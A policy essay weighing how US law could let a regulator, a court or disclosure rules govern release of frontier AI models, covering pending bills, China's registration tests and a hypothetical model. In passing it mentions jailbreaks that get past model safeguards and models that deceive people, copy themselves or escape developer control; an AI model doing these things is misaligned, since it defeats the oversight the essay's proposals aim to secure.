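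In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell conclude that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if Congress simply copied it. They define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results.

One difficulty with approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs is that the product changes after release. A pill has the same chemistry in every pharmacy, but customers connect a model to new tools, give it new instructions and retrain it, so the regulator must decide which changes create a new product. The FDA also approves a drug for particular uses, while people buy a general-purpose model because its uses aren't fixed in advance. Responsibility is also spread out, since one company may train the model, another modify it and a third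 put it into a product.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that harm from AI can spread, and that no one can yet attach reliable probabilities to the worst outcomes. Drug trials work because researchers can count injuries in a sample. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular injury, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. But an AI model may have hundreds of millions of users, and one of them could use it to start an epidemic. A trial with several thousand ordinary users would provide almost no information about that risk. Testers have to try to misuse the model themselves, and their results depend on their skill.

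Regulators may also not know what to look for. Khan's review for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) of OpenAI's blueprint found that measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors did not yet exist. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favor of licensed private verifiers, also says the tests "don't exist yet". *Certified Safe* itself lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each one among its main challenges. Without good tests, a regulator that must approve or reject each release can either refuse almost everything or approve companies for doing their paperwork.

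Supporters fairly reply that modern drug trials did not exist in 1938. Companies and the FDA developed them over decades, largely because sales depended on the results. But the early FDA could at least test a syrup for poison, and AI testers can do something comparable only for some risks. They already have usable tests for whether a model can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so requiring approval is defensible for those risks. For loss of control, the regulator would be approving models on evidence that nobody yet knows how to judge. *Certified Safe* similarly urged governments and companies to improve evaluations, define what makes a model ready for deployment and get better at tracking computing power before anyone adopted approval regulation.

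### China's registration system

China already requires something close to prior approval for generative AI services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a regulation that took effect in August 2023, applies to services offered to the public in China. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The text calls this a filing, but in practice a company needs the registration before it can launch. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews the application first, and then the national office reviews it.

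A technical standard published in 2024 set out what the provider had to test, until a national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 standard listed 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, breaches of business secrets and violations of privacy. The provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. To stop companies from blocking every political topic, the standard allowed the model to refuse no more than 5% of a list of permitted questions on subjects such as China's political system and history.

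The provider could run these tests itself or hire someone else to run them, but officials also put their own questions to the models. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed at first without getting a clear reason. It asked its peers, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Chinese models have also narrowed the gap with American ones, as Schiff and the other senators noted in August. Requiring approval therefore doesn't have to cripple an AI industry. But the Chinese system doesn't regulate training and exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so laboratories can build more capable models without approval. Its tests are also much easier than the ones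 an American regulator would need. A 90% pass rate may be enough for censorship, but a model that helped someone make a nerve agent one time in ten would be a disaster.

China's 2024 standard directed providers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it required no tests for these dangers. China therefore offers little evidence on whether prior approval can prevent a catastrophe. It offers better evidence for the fear that a government whose approval is required will use that power to control models' output. In the United States, such control would also bring a First Amendment challenge. An American approval law would need a closed list of the harms that justify a refusal, and the list in S. 2938 is far too open.

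## The case for letting a regulator test, delay and set conditions

A regulator can have the power to stop a dangerous model without having to approve every safe one. Under a review-and-objection system, it sees each new frontier model before release and can demand more tests, order a fix, allow the release on conditions or delay it. If it does none of these in time, the developer may launch.

### Why seeing every model may be enough

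Suppose a developer updates its chatbot so that it writes better emails but gains no new ability in biology or hacking. Under prior approval, the developer must still wait for the agency to sign off, and the wait is longer if the agency is short of staff. If the agency had a power to object instead, even one as small as CAISI could clear the update in a day and spend two months on a model that worries it.

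American drug law gave regulators a similar power in 1960, when Frances Kelsey received the application to sell thalidomide. Nobody had yet linked the drug to birth defects, so she could not have proved it dangerous, but she kept it off the market by objecting that the evidence was inadequate. An AI regulator would also need the right to object to missing evidence. If it could object only to proven danger, the developers that ran the fewest tests would be the least likely to face an objection.

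A power to object also makes the regulator explain itself. To block a release, it has to sign a document giving its reasons, which a court can examine. If every release needed approval, the agency could block one by never deciding. Supporters of prior approval reply that when the agency has to object, an overworked or timid one lets dangerous models out by doing nothing. The choice depends largely on which failure seems more likely and which would do more harm.

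### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, 2026. The act would require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Jacobs described civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer said the three were still asking experts for comments. They released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

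The draft would place evaluators inside companies to test models against government safety standards before both internal and external deployment, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. These evaluators would not have to negotiate for ten days of access to a finished model, as the testers of the imaginary Heron did, because they would already work in the building. They could also notice when the company's own engineers started using a model.

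The other texts have no equivalent to the clause on pace. CAISI could require a company to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit what goes into developing its models. It could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Another clause would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer could pass every test and still owe damages if its released model broke into someone's network. This liability would give developers a reason to keep looking for faults after the review period ends.

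### Senator Warner's access rules

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of five senators who signed the August letter to the administration. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act contains a 45-day rule for government access to a model before release, compared with up to 30 days under the voluntary executive order.

A separate Warner bill, the Secure AI Act (S. 5061), sets a shorter period and makes the National Security Agency the tester. Developers would have to give the agency access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The agency is well suited to judging whether a model can break into computer systems, but less clearly suited to testing in biology, where CAISI can bring in specialists from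 other departments.

A bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) in July would have the Commerce Secretary create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST within 90 days of the law passing. It defines a frontier model as any model or combination of models that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Because this definition depends on capability rather than training compute, it would cover a small but dangerous model, but a developer might not know whether its model was covered until somebody had tested it.

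An access rule ensures that the government sees the model in time, but it doesn't alone give the government power to act on what it finds. If the testers find a serious danger on day 40, the company can still launch on day 46. Access may still be the most useful clause to pass first, because the testers can start work before anyone has agreed on safety standards.

A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Warner in the Senate around the start of October, though two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed. Warner promised to keep trying, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

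### The FRONTIER Act in July and November

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts that they turned the oversight part of the draft Great American AI Act into the bill in only seven weeks. The July version sorted developers into tiers, and developers in each tier also had the duties of the tiers below.

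| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
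| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire an independent verification organization for continuous assessment |

The verification organization could inspect unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and the bill defines "acceptable" by weighing benefits against risks. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. Each violation of the reporting or verification rules could bring penalties of up to $1 million per day.

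The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition covers help with weapons, crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from its developer's or user's control. The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending".

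The bill would let the Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, which would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too close. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. If a final order directly followed a provisional one, the developer would be restricted for at most 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal.

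The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office sets out several other limits. Each order would have to include its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

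Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". The July bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the approach Lutnick used, but perhaps not rule it out. His letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, which a future secretary could call a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

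The bill gives the Secretary a strong power to intervene but doesn't guarantee that the government will see a model early enough to know when to use it. Developers could publish the required report on the day of release, so a government official might first see the model then. A verification organization would see it earlier, but only at the very large companies. A developer with $9 billion in AI spending could launch a model that no outsider had tested for catastrophic risk, and the Secretary would learn of any danger from the news or an incident report.

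Trahan's November revision differs most from the July bill on state law. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers about transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The revised bill leaves such laws in place but keeps a Commerce Department regulator, the private verification organizations and a federal power to block dangerous models.

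The old version offered federal oversight in exchange for control over the states, and some senators were discussing a similar bargain in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state laws. Two days later, ARI and its allies urged the Senate not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Keeping the state laws is probably the safer choice for a bill like FRONTIER, which lacks federal standards. But Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised bill, and Trahan says she is still talking to him.

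### The orders a regulator could issue

None of the three texts provides a complete range of orders from mild to severe. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), private verification organizations applying for a license would have to explain how they prescribe corrective action, but the Secretary's main tool is the emergency order. A regulator with no milder order available might ignore moderate problems or call them emergencies.

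Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for documents, evaluate the model, and require measures to reduce a risk when the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores the measures can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act has no waiting period before release, so the Commission may start its evaluation after customers have the model.

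An American statute could combine that range with a review before release. In the table below, the emergency terms and dollar amounts come from the July FRONTIER Act. The rest is one workable way to fill the gaps, and no bill contains it.

| Order | Finding it needs | How long it lasts | Penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for more tests | The evidence leaves a specific question about a listed danger open | Until the developer answers, with a limit on repeat requests | No release, and up to $1 million a day for withholding results |
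| Corrective order | The model or its safeguards have a stated fault | Until a retest shows that the fault is gone | Up to $1 million a day |
| Condition on release | General release would be too dangerous, but limited use would not | Six months, renewable after a new review | Up to $1 million a day, and loss of permission to release |
| Delay | No available condition would reduce a serious risk enough | 60 days, renewable once on new evidence | Up to $10 million a day |
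| Emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days if provisional, 90 days if final | Up to $10 million a day, and prosecution if willful |
| Withdrawal | After a hearing, no milder order would control a catastrophic risk | Until the developer shows that it has removed the danger | Up to $10 million a day, and prosecution if willful |

The regulator's power to request more tests needs the tightest limits. It looks harmless, but an unfriendly official could use it to stall a release indefinitely, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow. The law could require the regulator to send all its questions at once, and allow a second round only if the answers reveal something new.

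A corrective order makes sense when a fault has a known remedy. In June, an official who could order a fix and a retest might have gotten the new classifier from Anthropic without cutting off every Fable customer.

Conditions can make a dangerous product usable. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, which can cause birth defects, for a painful complication of leprosy. It restricted the drug to registered doctors, pharmacies and patients, and required pregnancy tests to keep it from people who might be pregnant. For an AI model, conditions might limit who can use it, require the company to filter certain requests or forbid it from publishing the model's weights.

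The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before lawmakers, would create emergency powers but no routine review before release. This approach is easy to explain and needs far fewer staff than testing every model. But the official who holds the powers depends on someone else to notice the danger, as Lutnick depended on Amazon's researchers in June. Neither emergency powers nor a withdrawal order can recall published weights, which is the best reason to make developers submit a model for review before they publish its weights.

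The fines also need to be large enough to deter early launches. A company just inside FRONTIER's top tier takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would cost it about a fifth of its daily revenue. A company ten times larger would lose about 2% and might launch early anyway. Fines set as a share of turnover, as in the EU, would work better for the largest developers.

### A biological risk with a limited release

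Suppose that before Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, was ready for release, Congress had passed a law giving the regulator 45 days of access and the power to issue the orders in the table.

The company notifies the regulator and hands over a version without safeguards. On the ninth day the testers report that Heron can help a novice with a dangerous pathogen, and the company answers, as before, that the model offers little beyond a good textbook. This time the regulator can ask for an experiment. One group of novices plans the work with Heron and a search engine, and another group uses only the search engine. Biologists then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

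By day 30, the results show that the novices with Heron made far fewer serious mistakes. That counts against the company under a definition like FRONTIER's, which excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere. The experiment shows that the textbook argument is wrong, but it doesn't prove that a novice could make the pathogen, which takes skilled laboratory work as well as a good plan.

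Vaccine researchers want Heron for the same knowledge that makes it dangerous, and most other people want it for writing code. So the regulator allows two versions rather than use its power to delay the whole release. The public gets Heron with a classifier that blocks requests about dangerous pathogens, after testers have spent the remaining days trying to get around it. If they need longer, the regulator briefly delays only the public version.

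The version without that classifier goes to a list of vetted laboratories. The regulator could start with those in the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and already requires FBI security checks. The company has to verify each user, keep records of requests and report any working jailbreak within a day. It may not publish the weights of either version. After six months it can apply for looser terms if the classifier has remained effective.

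The limited releases of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 suggest that such an arrangement is practical. It could still fail if someone stole the weights or if a vetted researcher shared an account.

Suppose a student finds a way around the public classifier in the third month. The regulator issues a corrective order with a five-day deadline. If the company misses it while instructions for the jailbreak spread, the Secretary can suspend the public version for up to 45 days without changing the laboratories' access. If the Secretary had only FRONTIER's emergency power, they could have restricted Heron to the same laboratories from the start, but only if they found that a catastrophe was present or impending and renewed that finding every 90 days.

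A licensing agency could have set the same conditions for Heron. The main practical difference would be that, under this system, the company's next coding assistant would reach customers when the review period ended, without needing anyone's approval.

### Objections

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, complains that such legislation would give agencies too much power. His complaint is strongest against the SAFE AI Act, which would let an agency limit the inputs to a model's development. The agency could then decide how much computing power a company uses for research, or how many AI agents it runs. That is a lot of power to delegate to CAISI, which had no permanent leader in November. The complaint is weaker against the July FRONTIER Act, because its orders expire and the Secretary bears the burden of proof. If these bills fail, the Commerce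 Department will still have its export letters, which have fewer limits than any of the powers in the bills.

A more specific danger is that officials could use conditions to bargain. To get its models back in June, Anthropic promised to provide the government with staff and computing power for joint research. A company due to launch a model next week may agree to terms that have little to do with the model's risks. The law should require officials to explain in writing how each condition addresses a particular risk. It should also let a company that disputes a condition launch while it appeals, as long as it complies with the condition in the meantime.

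The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay before most of its duties begin is harder to defend. Hashim and colleagues call it "a very, very long wait". If Congress had passed the draft on the day of its release, those duties would have started in June 2028. But the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. During the delay, the most comprehensive of the bills would therefore work much like the AI Kill Switch Act. The Secretary could stop models but would have little of the routine testing that would show when to do so.

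Some of this wait is reasonable, because CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write standards. But developers don't need a finished standard to hand over a model. Congress could make notice and access compulsory within weeks and phase in the other duties as the agency becomes ready. The July FRONTIER Act had a somewhat shorter wait, with 180 days for its main regulations and a year for the companies' first safety frameworks.

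A regulator with the power to object might also never use it. Bank supervision is a discouraging precedent, especially for a plan to place evaluators inside companies. American supervisors can examine a bank's records closely and order it to fix problems. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings about its safety and soundness. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Evaluators at an AI company could behave the same way, particularly if the model was popular and the White House wanted it on the market.

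A regulator that issues no orders in a year may be neglecting its job, or it may have persuaded every company to fix its models before the review period ended. Counting orders would not show which. The July FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary report to Congress twice a year on the use of the emergency power, but a report on orders leaves out the models that the Secretary decided not to stop. The law could require the regulator to publish a short statement, signed by an official, whenever a review period ends without an objection. The statement would list the tests the regulator ran, the dangers it found and its reasons for allowing the release.

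## The case for leaving the power to block with a court

The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision in court later. Under Anthropic's proposal, officials would have to persuade a judge before they could keep a model off the market.

### Why make officials ask a judge

A president can fire a Commerce Secretary who refuses to punish a company, but can't fire a federal judge. In March 2026 Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, accusing the government of violating its constitutional rights, The Verge reported in *Senate Democrats are trying to ‘codify’ Anthropic’s red lines on autonomous weapons*. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted the company a preliminary injunction, a court order that normally holds until the case ends, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental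 AI Deployments*.

A lawsuit also forces officials to produce their evidence. The Cato Institute complained that in June the administration had effectively shut down major models "without any public explanation". In court, Lutnick would have had to describe the Fable jailbreak in sworn statements, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests showing that weaker models found the same flaws. A judge would seal some of the material to keep working exploits or instructions for a pathogen from being published. But someone outside the executive branch would still read it, and the public would normally get at least a redacted opinion.

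The government would also carry the burden of proof, so a model would go on sale if the evidence was inconclusive. Supporters can argue that this counters regulators' incentive to delay useful products. But because the developer holds most of the evidence, the government would need strong powers to obtain information before it sues.

Court control protects companies against officials who block too much, but it doesn't help when officials block too little, because a judge can't stop a model unless the government brings a case. A White House that wanted to help a favored company could tell the Commerce Department not to sue.

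### Ordering a block and reviewing one

Nearly every proposal gives the courts some role, but it matters who has to start the case. Under a law like the July FRONTIER Act, the company has to challenge the order blocking its model, and the model stays off the market in the meantime, so a slow court hurts the company. Judges reviewing an agency's order also don't usually ask whether they would have made the same choice.

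If only a court can block a model, the government must file a case, and the model stays available unless the judge grants a temporary order against it. Delays in court therefore disadvantage the government. The judge also decides directly whether the model is dangerous, rather than reviewing someone else's decision.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June Anthropic (2026) published an *Advanced AI Framework* that listed several ways to block unsafe models, including "court enforcement". The company later turned its ideas into a bill and circulated the confidential draft in Congress. Politico published the draft on October 16, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

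Only the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model's release or use. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would register with the department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). An evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore wait until the end to report it.

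The department would need to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a clause requiring the court to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

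The draft would prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model, and would prevent state legislatures and state courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. In September, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The draft could end such attempts. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make an order against a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law.

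The draft might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's, though. That letter came from the Commerce Department, and Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a reply to critics that the proposal would not replace export controls (in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If Cimino is right, the draft would leave Anthropic without the main protection it wanted.

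### A threshold written by a company it would bind

Mark Neely, a technology governance adviser, wrote that regulated parties tend to set the bar "where the proposer can clear it". But in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) also gave Anthropic some credit, because a test that a court can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles. Both points are fair. A developer that breaks a promise may lose some goodwill, but defying an injunction would put it in contempt of court.

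Anthropic took the numbers from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same ones, but Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The draft is easier on developers mainly in its other terms, and Anthropic's own June framework is a useful comparison for those.

The framework warned that developers would shop for lenient evaluators. It suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators, rate them and assign the best ones at random. The draft has no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The framework also opposed displacing state law unless the federal regime at least matched the framework's strongest proposals. Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the draft's language on state law, which he called "not precise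 enough".

The more important difference for a court is what the government must prove. Under the framework, an agency could seek a ban on further releases because a developer had skipped an evaluation, or because the evaluator had too little time or access. A judge could settle either question from a few documents. Under the draft as reported, the department can obtain a block only by proving that a catastrophe is imminent, which is much harder to do quickly.

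### What "imminent" would exclude

In ordinary use, an imminent danger is one that is about to happen. The FRONTIER Act's wording, "present or impending", adds little to that.

Many of the dangers testers look for take time to develop. Suppose testers show that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, would help a novice make a pathogen. Nobody may be planning an attack on launch day, and the first person to try might need a year in a laboratory. The company's lawyers would argue the risk was serious but not imminent. They could say the same about a model that becomes dangerous only after customers connect it to better tools.

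Cimino compared the draft to how officials handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. The laws on those dangers suggest a better definition, based on whether harm could come before a slower remedy could prevent it. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a workplace danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the normal enforcement process could remove the danger. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treats a chemical risk as imminent if the injury is likely to come before an ordinary rule could prevent it.

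Applied to AI, that approach would cover a developer about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, since no later remedy could recall them. It would not work well with the rest of Anthropic's draft, which contains no slower remedy. Hashim points out that under the draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. In chemical law the emergency lawsuit backs up a system of routine regulation, but in the draft it would be nearly the only tool the government had. Under the chemical statute, courts must also ignore costs when deciding whether a substance is an imminent hazard, whereas the draft would make them consider the developer's losses.

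### Merger review as a model

American merger law is a more complete example of court control. Before 1976 the government often had to challenge completed mergers. El Paso Natural Gas bought a competitor in 1957, and the government needed 17 years to separate the two. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies give notice of large mergers and wait, so that a court could act before the companies combined. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo than a merger.

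The companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then normally wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies can merge. In about 2% of cases an agency makes a "second request", a demand for internal documents and data that can total millions of pages. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied. By the end of that period the agency must ask a federal court for an injunction or let the merger proceed, unless the companies agree to wait longer.

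Congress could apply the same sequence to AI models. No bill does so yet, and the times for a model below are estimates.

| Step | Time in a merger | Step for a model | Possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and first wait | 30 days | Developer hands over the model and testers examine it | 30 days |
| Companies answer the second request | Two to six months | Developer supplies internal results and runs extra experiments | 30 days |
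| Second wait | 30 days, often longer by agreement | Officials study the answers and decide whether to sue | 30 days |
| Injunction case | One to ten months | Judge hears both sides and rules | 30 days |
| Total if contested | Five to 18 months | | About four months |

Most reviews would end after the first 30 days, about as long as Trump's executive order allowed for government access. A contested case would take about four months even if everyone kept to a fast schedule. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and had Mythos 5.1 ready by September, so a model could be out of date before the judge ruled on it.

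Few developers would wait that long. Companies facing a merger challenge often settle or abandon the deal, and an AI developer would probably add safeguards or withdraw the model. That may be a good result, but it would come from a private negotiation, and the judge might never see the evidence. Merger law partly addresses this problem by requiring the Justice Department, when it settles a merger case it has filed, to publish the terms, invite comments and get a judge's approval. A similar rule would have let outsiders scrutinize the promises Anthropic made in June.

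The merger system hasn't kept politics out, either. In July 2025 the Justice Department fired two senior antitrust officials after a dispute over its settlement with Hewlett Packard Enterprise. One of them later said that politically connected lobbyists had influenced the deal.

### The model while the judge decides

Judges can act quickly. In June 2023 the FTC asked a federal court to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard. The court froze the deal the next day, held five days of hearings and ruled for Microsoft four weeks after the request. But the FTC had already investigated the deal for more than a year, and its case against the merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons took more than nine months to reach an injunction.

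AI cases would sometimes be harder. Judges decide patent disputes in which experts disagree, and they can appoint their own expert, but they usually have months to reach a decision. In Heron's case, a judge would have to decide whether the government's biologists or the company's are right about how much the model helps a novice. A judge can read the results of one well-designed experiment in ten days, but probably can't resolve a dispute over whether a model might escape its developer's control.

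A judge can act before resolving the whole dispute. Federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side, and it can last up to 14 days before any extension. Under the workplace safety law, the limit is five days. Mowshowitz argues that this undermines Cimino's comparison, because the workplace procedure lets officials stop the danger before the case is argued. He thinks AI law should openly adopt the rule "take it down first and we argue about it later", because some mistakes with frontier models can't be undone.

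A restraining order could be enough for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the company can switch it off and the public would face the risk for only hours or days. An order is a poor safeguard when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because even a day's delay could let the weights out, and a court can't recall them. Accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no waiting period before release. A law that relies on courts should add one, at least for published weights, and extend it automatically when the government sues.

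Anthropic's framework contains another possible compromise, in which the agency could act first when danger is imminent, and its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government would still have to prove its case to a judge, but the public wouldn't bear the risk while waiting for a ruling. Cimino accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", so the company may be willing to move toward this arrangement.

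### The talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune spent the fall negotiating a bill that might have settled the courts' role. Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks, and Thune was the Republican majority leader. According to Stan, Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* described a dispute over how far the bill should go. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quoted Thune as saying of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", but reported that President Trump saw no role for Congress.

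The duty of care in the senators' draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The court seems to come in only after the government has acted, though the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

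The senators were close to proposing a bill in late October when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl story relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". If that phrase meant a power to issue blocking orders without a judge, the objection would fit Anthropic's earlier position. If it meant only a continuing right to ask a court for such orders, Anthropic was objecting to something close to the central power in its own draft.

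## The case for mandatory disclosure and audits without a government veto

Some opponents of a Commerce Department veto also oppose giving one to a judge. They would require developers to test their models, publish what they find and submit to outside audits, but let the company decide whether to launch. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require at least part of this. The European Union has similar rules, but it can also pull a model from the market after release.

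### Why leave the decision with the developer

A government veto is only as reliable as the tests used to decide it. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, although US and British testers had examined them. An official safety certificate would have been out of date just as quickly. There is no accepted test for loss of control or, Khan adds, for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

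A bad test leads to a wrong decision with legal force if a regulator must decide on such evidence, but if the developer only has to publish the test, critics can challenge the method and the next company can use a better one. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in useless rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. Disclosure laws make companies produce the evidence that governments will need to write later rules.

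The duties also continue after launch, when users find new ways to misuse a model. Brookings praises California's law for creating "a continuous feedback loop rather than a one-time compliance moment".

Another danger is that a veto gives officials power over products. A company that needs permission to launch has to stay friendly with whoever grants it. Even Khan, who is critical of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, says avoiding "a single government censor between a company and release" is a legitimate aim.

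Mandatory disclosure and audits are also easier to pass into law than a government veto. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later.

Supporters expect companies to behave well because of outside pressure. They think customers and journalists will read the reports, auditors will catch false ones, attorneys general will seek fines, and injured people will sue.

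### How the three state laws work

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and what it does then.

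The company chooses most of the content of its framework, but its legal duty to follow the framework makes those promises enforceable. If the framework rules out releasing a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, releasing one violates state law.

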